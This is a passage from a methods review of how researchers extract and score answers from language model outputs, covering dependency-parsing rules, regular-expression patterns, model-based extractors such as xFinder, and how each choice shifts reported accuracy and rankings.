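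For step 8, Flati and colleagues' program follows the grammatical links from the first answer to the rest, extracting "philosopher", "polymath", "student" and "teacher" from Wikipedia's definition of Aristotle. Some replies have only a comma between answers. *Ensuring Readability and Data-fidelity using Head-modifier Templates in Deep Type Description Generation* (2019) handles "American singer, producer" by finding the root and the terms parallel to it, so both occupations count. Verbs are harder because two joined verbs may or may not share an object. In Schuster and Manning's examples, "cameras" is the object of both verbs in "buys and sells cameras", but "a movie" is the object of only the second verb in "reading or watching a movie". They found no grammatical clue to separate the two cases, so their program leaves such objects attached to one verb.

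The same procedure works for properties, because the complement can be an adjective. In "Ripe bananas are yellow", "yellow" is the complement and "ripe" modifies "bananas", so the program records "yellow". A researcher who wants every property in a text might collect the modifiers instead. Scherer, Bhowmik and Scherep (2022) did this in *Event and Entity Extraction from Generated Video Captions* to find properties such as "round" in "round ball".

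### One reply, step by step

Suppose the model replies, "Good question! It is a kind of wooden string instrument." The first sentence has no clause about the violin, so the program moves on. A parser that uses the Universal Dependencies labels would analyse the second sentence as follows:

| Word | Depends on | Label | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | kind | nsubj | subject |
| is | kind | cop | verb linking subject and complement |
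| a | kind | det | article |
| kind | – | root | head of the sentence |
| of | instrument | case | preposition |
| wooden | instrument | amod | adjective modifying a noun |
| string | instrument | compound | noun modifying a noun |
| instrument | kind | nmod | noun phrase modifying a noun |

The program works out that "It" refers to the violin and finds the complement, "kind". Since "kind" is on its list, it follows the "nmod" link to "instrument". It then collects the modifiers "wooden" and "string", finds no "not" or "and", and records "wooden string instrument" with the head noun "instrument". The first-noun rule would have recorded "question".

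The program has to match the parser's labels. In this scheme the complement is the root, but spaCy's English models make "is" the root. A program written for one scheme could therefore return "no answer" for nearly every reply parsed with the other.

### Three results for the violin

The choice of rule can change an answer's share by a large amount. Suppose a model continues "A violin is a" in these ways, with invented probabilities:

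| Continuation | Probability | First noun | Head noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| "string instrument" | 0.40 | string | instrument |
| "musical instrument" | 0.25 | instrument | instrument |
| "instrument" | 0.10 | instrument | instrument |
| "wooden string instrument" | 0.10 | string | instrument |
| "fiddle" | 0.05 | fiddle | fiddle |
| Other | 0.10 | other | other |

If each word is one token, the probability of "instrument" as the next token is 0.10. The first-noun rule gives "string" 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 and "instrument" 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. The head-noun rule gives "instrument" 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.85.

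The next-token figure is correct, but it only measures how often the model writes "instrument" straight after "a". A real model would probably give it less than 0.10, because English requires "an instrument". The first-noun rule's 0.50 for "string" is an extraction error, since none of these replies describes a violin as a string. With 100 sampled replies, the standard error of each share would be at most 0.05, so chance could not plausibly explain the difference between 0.35 and 0.85.

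### What the head noun leaves out

The head noun shows that the model calls a violin an instrument, but not what sort of instrument. Suppose a second model writes "wind instrument" wherever the first writes "string instrument". The head-noun rule gives "instrument" 0.85 for both models, even though half of the second model's replies are wrong.

Keeping the full phrase solves this problem. The researcher can then count answers at several levels of detail:

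| Answer | Replies that count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| instrument | all four phrases that end in "instrument" | 0.85 |
| string instrument | "string instrument", "wooden string instrument" | 0.50 |
| wooden string instrument | "wooden string instrument" | 0.10 |

The shares add up to more than one because each level includes the next. "Musical instrument" is a correct reply that leaves the strings out, so the 0.50 doesn't mean that the model is unsure whether a violin has strings. A question about the type of instrument would test that better.

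Some compounds name something quite different from their head noun, as "prairie dog" does not name a dog. Scherer and colleagues' program joins a noun to the words that modify it and checks whether WordNet, an electronic dictionary, lists the result. If it doesn't, the program drops the first or last word and tries again. This keeps compounds such as "living room" and "New York City" whole.

In other cases, the right answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. Boella and Di Caro's program extracted "sequence of instructions" from a definition of an algorithm, while the people who labelled the sentence had chosen "instructions". Taking only the head noun would give "sequence". Boella and Di Caro consider both longer and shorter answers valid, depending on the use.

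### Tests on encyclopedia text

Flati and colleagues' program found at least one answer for over 96% of 3.8 million Wikipedia pages. On a random sample of 1,000 pages, 94.8% of the answers it extracted were correct, and it found 90.2% of the correct answers. It found no answer for a page on bombings in 2010 because the opening sentence, "A series of bomb explosions destroyed several buildings in Baghdad", has no "is" followed by a category.

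These results suggest that the method works well on clear definitions. But Wikipedia's guidelines ask writers to begin a page with a definition, and a language model's text may not begin with one. Flati and colleagues also didn't report how well the first-noun rule does on the same pages, so their figures don't show how much the parser helped.

Boella and Di Caro came closer to measuring the benefit of parsing. They used a set of 4,619 Wikipedia sentences, of which 1,908 were definitions, and tried to extract both the thing defined and its category. They compared their program, which used dependency links, with an earlier one that used patterns of words:

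| | Word patterns | Dependency links |
|---|---|---|
| Share of extracted pairs that were correct | 78.6% | 83.1% |
| Share of correct pairs found | 60.7% | 68.6% |
| F-score | 68.6 | 75.2 |

The new program also used two trained classifiers to predict whether each noun was the thing defined or its category, so parsing alone does not explain the improvement of 6.6 points. The comparison is slightly uneven too. The earlier work had not reported what share of the pairs it found, so Boella and Di Caro used its result on the easier task of recognising definitions instead.

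### Tests on generated text

Studies of model-written text mostly use a parser without measuring what it adds. None of the studies described here compares a parser-based rule with the first-noun rule on the same replies.

Aina and Linzen checked how accurately their program identified the structure of GPT-2's sentences. The program looked at whether the parser had labelled the key noun as an object or a subject. If the noun modified another, as in "the contract clauses", the program used the head noun instead.

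Aina and Linzen also corrected a common parser error. The parser sometimes labelled a noun as an object even though the verb straight after it had no other subject. In such cases, the program changed the label to "subject". They describe this correction as crucial for sentences with a missing comma.

For each type of ambiguity, a linguist labelled 80 of GPT-2's sentences by hand:

| Example of an ambiguous prompt | Program's agreement with the linguist |
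|---|---|
| "The employees understood the contract" | 99% |
| "Even though the band left the party" | 95% |
| "Mary thinks that the pants suit" | 91% |

The last result may somewhat overstate the program's performance. In these sentences, a word such as "suit" could be a noun or a verb, and the program relied on the part-of-speech label. The researchers had already removed four items for which the tagger mislabeled the original, human-written sentences.

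A program that agrees with a linguist on 95% of sentences can still be too inaccurate to measure a rare answer. For prompts like the one about the band, only 3% of GPT-2's continuations started a new clause with the key noun, which is less than the program's 5% rate of disagreement. The disagreements were over sentences that the linguist found unclear, so the 3% may still be about right. But a researcher who reports such a small share should read the continuations counted in it.

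Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi (2021), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction*, compared three ways of extracting triples of subject, relation and object from a sentence: spaCy, a library called Textacy, and their own extension of the spaCy method. They had BERT-type models predict the missing word in a sentence, filled the blank with the top prediction, and extracted triples from the completed sentence. The paper shows the results for two sentences. One begins "The ad shown during the Super Bowl" and ends "was paid by Sony", and the other is about a court case on whether people need Gaelic to teach in Dublin colleges.

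| Program | Advertisement | Court case |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy | nothing | (the Court of Justice, accepted in, Groner) |
| Textacy | (ad, was paid, Sony) | (Gaelic, to be required, to teach in Dublin colleges) |
| Custom | (ad, shown by, The Super Bowl), (ad, paid by, Sony) | (Dublin colleges, teach, Gaelic) |

Swamy and colleagues report that their own program finds many more triples, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because they give no accuracy figure and two of its three triples here are wrong. The Super Bowl was the occasion for the advertisement but did not show it, and the court case was not about colleges teaching Gaelic.

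Some of the triples also reveal nothing about the model. The words to fill in were "Sony" and "Gaelic", and the researchers supplied the rest of each sentence. Neither of spaCy's results contains the missing word, nor does the triple about the Super Bowl, so the program could extract the same triple whatever the model had predicted.

The researchers then used the triples to compare models by counting the changes needed to turn one model's set into another's. For facts about birthplaces, a RoBERTa model they were training was 141.25 changes away from the published RoBERTa after one pass through its training text, and 121.50 after seven. Some of this drop probably reflects learning, but a poorly trained model may also produce ungrammatical sentences that the parser misreads, which would add to the distance.

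In *Steamroller Problems*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2024) applied a parser to longer texts. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro true-or-false logic problems in December 2023 and extracted the facts that each model stated in its reasoning. An earlier study had used a strict grammar and counted any proof that did not fit it as wrong. McGinness and Baumgartner instead combined the spaCy parser with their own extraction rules and a tool for resolving pronouns.

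In one example, a model concludes that Sally is a lepidopteran, "which means she is not hot and not sunny". The program correctly replaces "she" with "Sally" and keeps the "not". But its list of extracted facts includes "Sally is not hot" and omits "Sally is not sunny", so the program seems to have missed the phrase after "and".

The paper doesn't report how often such errors occurred, but one result suggests that they mattered. When GPT-3.5 had to explain its steps without an example to follow, it answered about 65% of the questions correctly. The analysis of extracted facts covers only 194 of its replies in this condition, compared with 299 in each of the others, and 93% of those 194 were correct. The researchers had left out replies from which the program extracted nothing, which probably explains most of the 28-percentage-point difference in accuracy.

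Among the correct replies that remained, the program found on average only 2% of the facts the proof required. GPT-3.5 may have left the facts out or stated them in a form the rules missed. Its replies in this condition averaged over 460 tokens, so the second explanation is worth checking by reading a sample of them.

Scherer and colleagues tested their program on machine-written video captions. From "A boy and a girl are seen playing football", the program correctly extracts both children as the subjects of "play". This test has a different limitation, because the researchers created the reference answers by running the same program on human-written captions. If the program makes the same mistake on both captions, the mistake counts as a match. The scores therefore measure how similar the captions are more than how accurately the program analyzes them.

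### Newer parsers

Recent work has focused on improving parsers by using language models to parse sentences or correct existing parses. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on full dependency parsing without examples or further training. GPT-4o found the right head and label for 7.9% of words, compared with 88.6% for the Stanford parser, an established program. But it labelled 89.6% of parts of speech correctly.

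In the same paper, a language model criticised and repaired existing parses. On 100 sentences, this raised the share of words with the right head and label from 76.3% to 84.9%. The model judged parses correctly 50% of the time when asked for general criticism, and 95% of the time when the researchers pointed it to the ambiguous phrase.

Training makes a large difference. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* (2025) trained language models to label parts of speech, then heads and relations. Even a simpler single-step version matched or beat UDPipe 2.0, a standard parser. The researchers found no sign that the models had already seen the heads and relations of the English test sentences, but suspected that the models had seen the part-of-speech labels.

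None of this directly measures how much a more accurate parser improves answer extraction. The effect could be large, because extracting an answer often depends on several links. If a parser gets 93% of links right and the answer depends on four of them, all four would be right about 75% of the time (0.93⁴) if errors were independent. The real figure is probably higher, since errors tend to occur together in difficult sentences. A better parser also makes no difference if it only corrects links that the answer doesn't depend on.

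*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) is one of the studies that use parsing for a purpose other than finding the answer. It applies a detailed grammar of English to news text to find out how the grammar of models' writing differs from that of human journalists.

### Where parsers fail

Many replies are fragments, such as "String instrument" or an item in a list. They have no subject or verb, so the procedure returns "no answer" even when the reply is correct. The simplest remedy is to attach the fragment to the prompt and parse the full sentence, such as "A violin is a string instrument". If the prompt is a question, the researcher must first turn it into a statement.

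Other fragments have little grammatical structure. Schuster and Manning converted sentences from an older type of parse into dependency links and got 94.5% of the heads and labels right for blogs, but 91.4% for emails. They attribute the lower figure to company email signatures. They started from hand-made parses, so a parser working from the raw text would probably do worse. Headings, tables and contact details in chat models' output may cause similar trouble.

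Unusual words are another source of error. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, used spaCy to reduce verbs to their dictionary form, so that "chased" would match "chase". Several of their verbs, including "gavel" and "neigh", were missing from spaCy's vocabulary, so their program rejected correct answers. They added a table of these verbs' forms.

The finished program, which also compared the meanings of longer answers, matched human judgement on 98.95% of the replies checked. Most of the errors involved incomplete answers, such as "cross-examined" instead of "cross-examine the lawyer". The check covered only questions about plausible sentences. The paper gives no such figure for the other half of the test, which used implausible sentences such as "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted".

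Unusual sentence structures probably cause errors too. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) cites earlier evidence that parsers tend to produce structures they have seen in training. In its own tests of conventional parsers, between 83% and 96% of these familiar structures were correct. Using invented words or strange sentences to rule out memorised answers therefore also makes the parser less reliable.

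Long replies contain more pronouns and more statements about the same thing. For example, a reply might read, "One might think a violin is a kind of guitar. In fact, it is played with a bow." The first sentence has a clause with the right subject, a complement and no "not", so the program records "guitar". Even a perfect parse would not prevent this error, because the program has no rule for "might think". It would need a list of such phrases, or the researcher could have a second language model read the reply.

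Splitting long sentences into separate claims can help, but it can also introduce errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) notes that a parser-based splitter keeps the original wording but often produces ungrammatical pieces, which the researchers had GPT-3.5 turn into proper sentences. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) warns that language models can add something that was not in the original.

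Parsers learn from sentences that people have labelled by hand, so they tend to be weaker in languages with few such sentences, and some languages have no parser at all. Rules written for English may also need changing for other languages. Russian normally leaves out "is" in the present tense, so a program that looks for the verb would find nothing. Universal Dependencies makes this easier to handle because it treats the complement as the root whether or not there is a verb.

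The benefit of parsing also varies between languages. In French, "string instrument" is *instrument à cordes*, where the first noun is the head noun. German uses a single word, *Saiteninstrument*, so the first-noun rule records the whole answer. A parser would therefore help less with the violin question in French or German than in English.

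## Answer patterns, language-model extractors and matching

Researchers can avoid much of the parsing work by telling the model to end its reply in a set format, such as "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A program then searches for those words and records what follows. Researchers also commonly give the whole reply to a second language model and ask it which answer the first model gave.

### Finding an answer and matching it

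After finding an answer, the program must check whether it means the same as the correct one. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "2.00" and "2$", which should count as the same amount.

Suppose the question is how many legs a spider has and the correct answer on file is "8". The program looks for "Final answer:" and accepts only an exact match:

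| Reply (constructed) | Answer found | Matches "8"? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Final answer: 8" | 8 | yes | right |
| "Final answer: eight" | eight | no | wrong |
| "So a spider has 8 legs." | none | – | wrong |
| "Final answer: 6" | 6 | no | wrong |

The model made a mistake only in the last reply. A better search would find the answer in "So a spider has 8 legs", but accepting "eight" requires a comparison that treats it as the same answer as "8".

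Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure separately. They ran 36 open-weight models on 15 tests and told each model to end with "Final answer:". A large language model then judged whether each reply was correct, and the researchers used its verdicts as the reference. (In 3,212 checks, people agreed with 97.5% of the verdicts.) Here are some of the accuracy points that models lost when a pattern-based program did the scoring instead:

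| Model and type of test | Lost in finding | Lost in matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3 70B, questions about a passage | 0.1 | 18.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B, questions about a passage | 0.0 | 30.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 |

Llama-3 70B broke the format in over 60% of its mathematics replies. It lost only 29 points, because missing an answer lowers the score only if that answer was right. Gemma-3 4B followed the format almost perfectly on questions about a passage and still lost more than 29 points. The researchers attribute many such losses to wordy answers. The program compared answers to these questions by how many words they shared in the same order, so "He was born in 1939" would score poorly against "1939". On multiple choice, matching errors dropped Qwen-3 32B about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models.

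### Patterns and fallbacks

Programs usually search with regular expressions, which are short formulas that describe a stretch of text, such as "the words 'answer is' and everything after them". Models don't always follow the requested format, so many programs try several patterns in turn. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, asked 13 models to finish with "the answer is" and the full text of the chosen option. Their program goes through four steps and stops at the first that works:

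1. Take the text after the last "answer is".
2. Take the text after the last "Answer:".
3. Look for the exact text of any option.
4. Take the last sentence of the reply.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the first step was enough for 99.6% of Gemma-3-12B's replies. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it was enough for 73%, and the program used the last sentence for 17%. Nowak and colleagues read some of these replies and found mostly formatting faults, such as missing spaces. A poor fallback would have affected about one in six of the DeepSeek model's replies and one in 400 of Gemma's.

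Matching is a separate step in their program. A small model converts the extracted text and each option into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the program picks the option whose numbers are most similar to those of the extracted text. This lets it accept a paraphrase, but because one option is always the most similar, it would also pick one if the extracted text were "none of these is right".

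The standard program for MMLU-Pro has a cruder fallback that takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, found a case where a similar rule recorded "C" because the answer used that letter as a unit of measurement. They also point out that patterns built to find the "correct" option can fail when the question asks which option is not correct, because the model may call several options correct while working towards the one that isn't.

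### How the choice of pattern changes the ranking

Long reasoning gives a pattern more chances to match the wrong text. Jo and colleagues tested five models that reason before answering and compared five extraction rules. These are the scores of three models from the same family on MMLU-Pro, as percentages:

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase such as "The answer is" | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
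| Option letter in brackets near the end | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Answer field requested in the prompt | 52.6 | 59.5 | 45.8 |
| Many phrasings of "the answer is" | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| Last capital letter standing alone | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 |

The smallest model scores highest under the exact-phrase rule, the largest under the bracketed-letter rule, and the middle-sized one under the requested-field rule. Scores also differ far more between rules than between models. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, R1-Llama-8B scored 69.2% and the much larger Qwen3-32B scored 33.3% under one loose rule. When the prompt requested a particular format, they scored 54.8% and 93.5%.

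Jo and colleagues propose asking the model again instead of using patterns. They give it the original question, its own reply and the word "Answer:", then read the probability of each option letter. On MMLU, this method beat the best pattern for every model by 1.2 to 5.0 points and ranked the three Qwen3 models by size.

A higher score doesn't prove that the extraction is better, because the model may change its answer in the extra step. The researchers checked this by hand on 300 replies where the two methods disagreed, and the new method's answer matched the one in the reasoning far more often than the other method's did.

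Jo and colleagues also had other models do the final step. For Qwen3-32B's replies, a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters got 86.9%, close to the 87.1% Qwen3-32B got from its own replies. The small model is unlikely to have produced these answers without the replies, so it probably found nearly all of them in the text. For R1-Llama-8B's replies, the score rose from 68.8% to 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did the final step. Qwen3-8B may have extracted the answers more accurately, or it may have added some knowledge of its own. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps.

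### A second model as the extractor

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using four kinds of prompt. Four people read a total of 1,000 replies and recorded the option given in each reply, or "no valid answer". The researchers compared these records with the answers extracted by a set of patterns and by xFinder, a pair of language models trained for this task.

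They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. On the scale used here, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Prompt | Patterns and people | Larger xFinder and people | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Request to reason first | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Fixed answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
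| Worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

With a fixed format or worked examples, the patterns did almost as well as xFinder. Both did worse when the models reasoned first, although people still agreed with each other. (The probability of the option letters agreed least with people, at 74.7 for the plainest prompt.)

These errors were large enough to change the conclusion about whether reasoning improved accuracy. On a corrected subset of MMLU, the patterns found no answer in 8.2% of replies when the prompt asked for reasoning and in 0.6% when it fixed the format. When the patterns extracted the answers, the models' average accuracy was 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed format, so reasoning appeared to make no difference. When xFinder extracted them, accuracy was 60.3% with reasoning and 58.0% with the fixed format, a difference of 2.3 percentage points.

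xFinder made different mistakes. One model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then ended with "Answer: B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues count such replies as having no valid answer, but xFinder usually recorded an option. In a set of 1,000 replies altered so that the final answer contradicted the reasoning, the larger xFinder model flagged 1.9%. In another set, where each reply supported several answers, it flagged 10.9%. An examiner might reasonably accept "B. Africa" as the model's answer and mark it wrong. A researcher interested in knowledge would want to know that the same reply also named the right continent.

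A more serious problem is that an extractor may answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder replies that didn't settle on any option. In one version of the test, the larger xFinder model named an option for 58.9% of the replies, and 68.2% of those options were correct. At that rate, a model that never chose an option would score about 40%. In another version, the smaller xFinder model named an option for 96.9% of the replies, but only 23.1% of those options were correct. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so the smaller model was probably guessing.

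Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) report much better results in *LogicSkills*. They used GPT-4o to extract formulas and other answers to logic problems, and estimate that it was 98% to 99% accurate. To check it, they had GPT-4o itself compare 100 extracted answers with the original replies. It flagged five, and a person reviewed those and ten of the others, finding one clear error and one doubtful case. This is encouraging, but nobody read the other 85 replies, and GPT-4o could have missed its own mistakes. The reviewer found no errors in the ten unflagged replies, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26% among all the unflagged replies.

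Patterns can also extract answers better than a language model. *Noise or Nuance* (Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2025) used Qwen3-8B to complete 100 facts with a missing object. The objects were then extracted either with patterns that looked for numbers and capitalised words, or with Qwen3-8B itself. The F-score was 28.3 out of 100 with the patterns, 13.3 with the model, and 15.2 when the model was used only where the patterns found nothing.

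These scores measure whether the completed facts were true, so they are only indirect evidence about extraction. The patterns and the model found similar shares of the true answers (30.0% and 27.0%), but 26.8% of the patterns' answers were correct, compared with 8.8% of the model's. The patterns probably helped by discarding replies that contained no name or number, many of which would have been wrong anyway. This could raise the share of correct answers even if the model was just as good at reading the replies that did contain an answer.

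### Judging whether two answers match

In a second comparison, Clay and colleagues kept only answers that appeared at least twice. The language model had an F-score of 20.5, compared with 14.7 for a program that counted identical strings. The researchers suggest that the model could recognise "NYC" and "New York City" as the same place. This is a matching task, so the result doesn't contradict the advantage of patterns in finding names.

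Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier to do the matching. It reads the question, the model's reply and the correct answer, and predicts whether the reply is right. They also tried using it only when the patterns found no answer. The table shows how often each method agreed with the reference verdicts:

| Type of test | Patterns | Patterns, then classifier if nothing found | Classifier for every reply |
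|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

Using the classifier only when the patterns found nothing achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement on the first two types of test, and about two-fifths on mathematics. Most of the errors were therefore in replies where the patterns had found something. The comparison favors the classifier, because it learned from verdicts by the same language model that supplied the reference and may have learned that model's mistakes.

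Whether two answers match can depend on the question. For example, "in the spring" might match "April" if the question asks for a season but not if it asks for a month. For questions about a passage, the classifier's agreement fell from 89.2% to 84.2% when the researchers trained it without the question.

Larger language models can also act as judges, but some are very unreliable. Jo and colleagues had several models judge Qwen3-32B's answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The answers scored 3.1% when Qwen3-32B judged them itself, 49.5% with Qwen3-14B as the judge and 93.9% with R1-Llama-8B. Although Qwen3-32B was the largest of these three judges, people accepted 43 of the 92 answers it had rejected in a sample of 100 verdicts.

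### Grouping properties

For questions about the properties of things, researchers often have to group answers without a reference to compare them with. Hansen and Hebart (2022), in *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, asked GPT-3 for the properties of 1,854 objects. They repeated this 30 times with different examples in the prompt, then counted how often each property appeared. Their program prepared the lists as follows:

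1. Split each reply at the commas.
2. Remove nonsense, single words and circular statements such as "a rose is a rose".
3. Remove qualifiers such as "usually".
4. Cut clauses that begin with words like "that", "when" or "if".
5. Split combined properties, so that "it is a big tree" becomes "it is a tree" and "it is big".
6. Merge synonyms, such as "it is a car" and "it is an automobile".

The program found synonyms using WordNet, which groups words that share a meaning. Many words belong to several groups, so the program merged two words only if their most common meanings were in the same group. This replaced 4.3% of the properties.

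Merging matters because Hansen and Hebart then removed properties that appeared in too few of the 30 runs for an object, with a cutoff of four. Suppose "it is a car" appears in three runs and "it is an automobile" in three others. Both would be removed if counted separately, but the merged property appears in six runs and is kept. This is the same problem as surface-form competition, but with counts instead of probabilities.

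Removing rare properties changed the lists much more than merging synonyms did. It reduced the number of different properties from 63,467 to 11,683, and the average per object from 102 to 67. The shorter lists predicted people's judgements of similarity between objects just as well. But the removed properties may include true ones that GPT-3 rarely mentioned, so a property's absence from the shorter lists doesn't show that the model lacked the information.

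The earlier steps can also change what a model claimed. In three constructed examples, "it is dangerous when provoked" would become "it is dangerous", "it is usually red" would become "it is red", and splitting "it is a small elephant" would record that the thing is small, although a small elephant is still a large animal. Hansen and Hebart removed qualifiers from only 0.75% of properties and clauses from 1.83%, so the effect on their results was probably small, but it could be larger with newer models that hedge more.

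### Checking the extraction

A basic check is to report the extraction rate next to the accuracy. Rabern and colleagues reported both for a small Llama model that they trained to translate sentences into logic and to construct counterexamples. They tested it on judging which conclusions follow from a set of statements. After training, the share of replies that chose any conclusion fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, with the model often repeating the options or going round in circles instead. Overall accuracy fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, but this mostly reflected the missing answers, since accuracy among replies that chose a conclusion barely changed (37.7% before training and 35.0% after).

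The same effect can produce an apparent improvement. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models on five sets of questions, either removing words from the questions or telling the models to answer in a clipped style. With the ordinary baseline prompts, the extraction rate was below 95% in 45 of 80 combinations of model, test and condition.

In some of these cases, shortening the text seemed to make the model more accurate. Gemma-4-E4B gained 35.3 points on science and mathematics questions when told to write tersely, but its extraction rate also rose, from 49% to 88%. If about 91% of the extracted answers were right both times, the extra extracted answers would explain the whole gain. The ordinary replies also had a limit of 400 tokens, so some may have stopped before reaching an answer, and a better extraction pattern would not have helped with those.

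The lowest extraction rate was 3.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CommonsenseQA with a prompt that didn't request an answer format. Its score appeared to rise by 5 points when Adeyemi and colleagues removed words from the questions. They decided to report such gains only if the baseline extraction rate was at least 95%.

As with the first-noun rule, the extraction rate can be high even when extracted answers are wrong, so someone also has to read a sample of the replies. In the same study, Qwen3.5-9B scored below random guessing on three multiple-choice tests, and the extraction rates did not explain why. Reading the replies might show whether the model chose wrong options or the program recorded the wrong letters.

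The sample should include every model and type of prompt. It should also include answers scored as right, because an extractor that solves the question itself tends to produce right answers. People can record each reply's answer before seeing the extracted one, so that it doesn't influence them. A sample of 100 replies can detect a serious problem but gives only a rough error rate. Two errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 7%.

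Finally, the researcher can recompute the result with a second rule. A quick way is to count every missing answer as wrong, then count every one as right. In Molfese and colleagues' experiment, this gives a pattern-based accuracy between 57.6% and 65.8% with reasoning, and between 57.7% and 58.3% with a fixed format. The ranges overlap, so the researcher cannot tell from the patterns alone whether reasoning helped. The ranges are also valid only if the program read every extracted answer correctly, so a different kind of extractor is a better second test. With xFinder, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with reasoning, but xFinder agreed with people less often on replies with reasoning, so the next step would be to check those replies by hand.

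## Comparisons on facts, multiple choice and opinions

Several studies have put the same questions to the same models with both methods. The methods gave almost identical results in some studies but different answers to most of the questions in others. How closely they agree depends largely on whether the model starts its reply with the answer.

### Facts, with and without a list of options

Wu and colleagues compared generated text with lists of 100 candidate answers, using both human-written prompts and prompts that list 50 example pairs, such as "Feynman 1918", in place of the question.

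They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-7B, Falcon-7B and Pythia-12B on 12 kinds of fact, including capitals, official languages and the positions that athletes play. For comparison, they also used prompts that an earlier study had extracted automatically from text. Some were very odd, such as a country's name followed by "united states embassy in" as a prompt for its capital.

| Way of asking | Correct answer in the generated text | Correct answer most probable of 100 |
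|---|---|---|
| Example pairs | 61% | 78% |
| Human-written prompts | 45% | 71% |
| Automatically extracted prompts | 32% | 50% |

Replacing the human-written prompts with example pairs raised the first score by 16 percentage points and the second by 7. The examples show the model what the question is and what form the answer should take. The second gain was probably smaller because knowing the form matters less when the researcher scores only answers of the right kind.

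The two columns are not directly comparable, because only the second test has a list of options. The list is not in the prompt, but the researcher considers only the answers on it. For example, Wu and colleagues' data includes the birth date of the musician Brian May, 19 July 1947. The wrong options printed in the paper are 24 December 1931, 1 December 1976 and 23 August 1964. A model that had learned only the year could easily pick the right date from such a list, but it would rarely write the right day and month without one.

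Suppose a model gives the wrong date, "18 July 1947", a probability of 0.30 and the correct date, "19 July 1947", 0.25 (invented figures). With greedy decoding it writes the wrong date and fails the generation test. If 18 July is not among the 100 options in the other test, the model passes that one. The gap between the columns therefore doesn't measure how much the model knows but fails to write down.

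The lists also vary in difficulty. In a larger test with example pairs, Wu and colleagues found that 49 models, on average, ranked the correct option first for 99% of publication dates, 67% of birth dates and 12% of questions about who someone's teacher was. The models are unlikely to know publication dates so much better than birth dates, so something in the publication-date lists, such as the format of the dates, may have revealed the answer.

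### Chat-tuned models and bare lists

In the same larger test, 12 of 13 chat-tuned models scored below their base versions. These are some of the results:

| Model | Base version | Chat-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 69.9% | 69.3% |
| Llama2-70B | 84.6% | 73.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.3% | 63.9% or 75.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 74.9% | 51.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 83.2% | 83.5% or 81.7% |

The two tuned versions of Mistral-7B come from different developers and differ by 11 points, so the loss depends heavily on the tuning. Testing the tuned models with ordinary questions would show how much of the loss comes from the bare-list format, but chat models often don't start their replies with the answer.

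### Openings and refusals

Multiple-choice questions make the two methods easier to compare, since the prompt lists the options and each method records one of them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six chat models on exam questions from MMLU and on 414 questions about public issues from American opinion surveys. They compared the most probable option letter at the start of the reply with the option the model chose in its full text. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two differ.

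They asked each question ten times with the options in a different order, using greedy decoding. To find the answers in the text, they trained a language model on about 2,000 hand-labelled replies. This model was right about 99% of the time, compared with 55% for a simple search for matching text.

The mismatch rate on the opinion questions was 66.2% for the smallest model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and as low as 13.3% for the 70B version. The 7B model often began its response with a word such as "Sure", and it refused to answer about half of the opinion questions. A researcher who reads only the probabilities of the answer letters gets an answer to every question, including those the model would refuse.

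Refusals affected the exam questions too. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios", so its generated text scored zero there. Its letter probabilities may still have contained some information about the right answers. The refusals are the correct result for a study of how the model responds to users, but they don't show that it lacks the knowledge.

Telling models to start their answer with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them, but showing them an example of the format could increase it. The example ended with "Answer: C", and Llama 2 70B then gave "C" the highest probability on about 85% of the opinion questions. Its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

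In a follow-up on MMLU, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Google's Gemma 7B:

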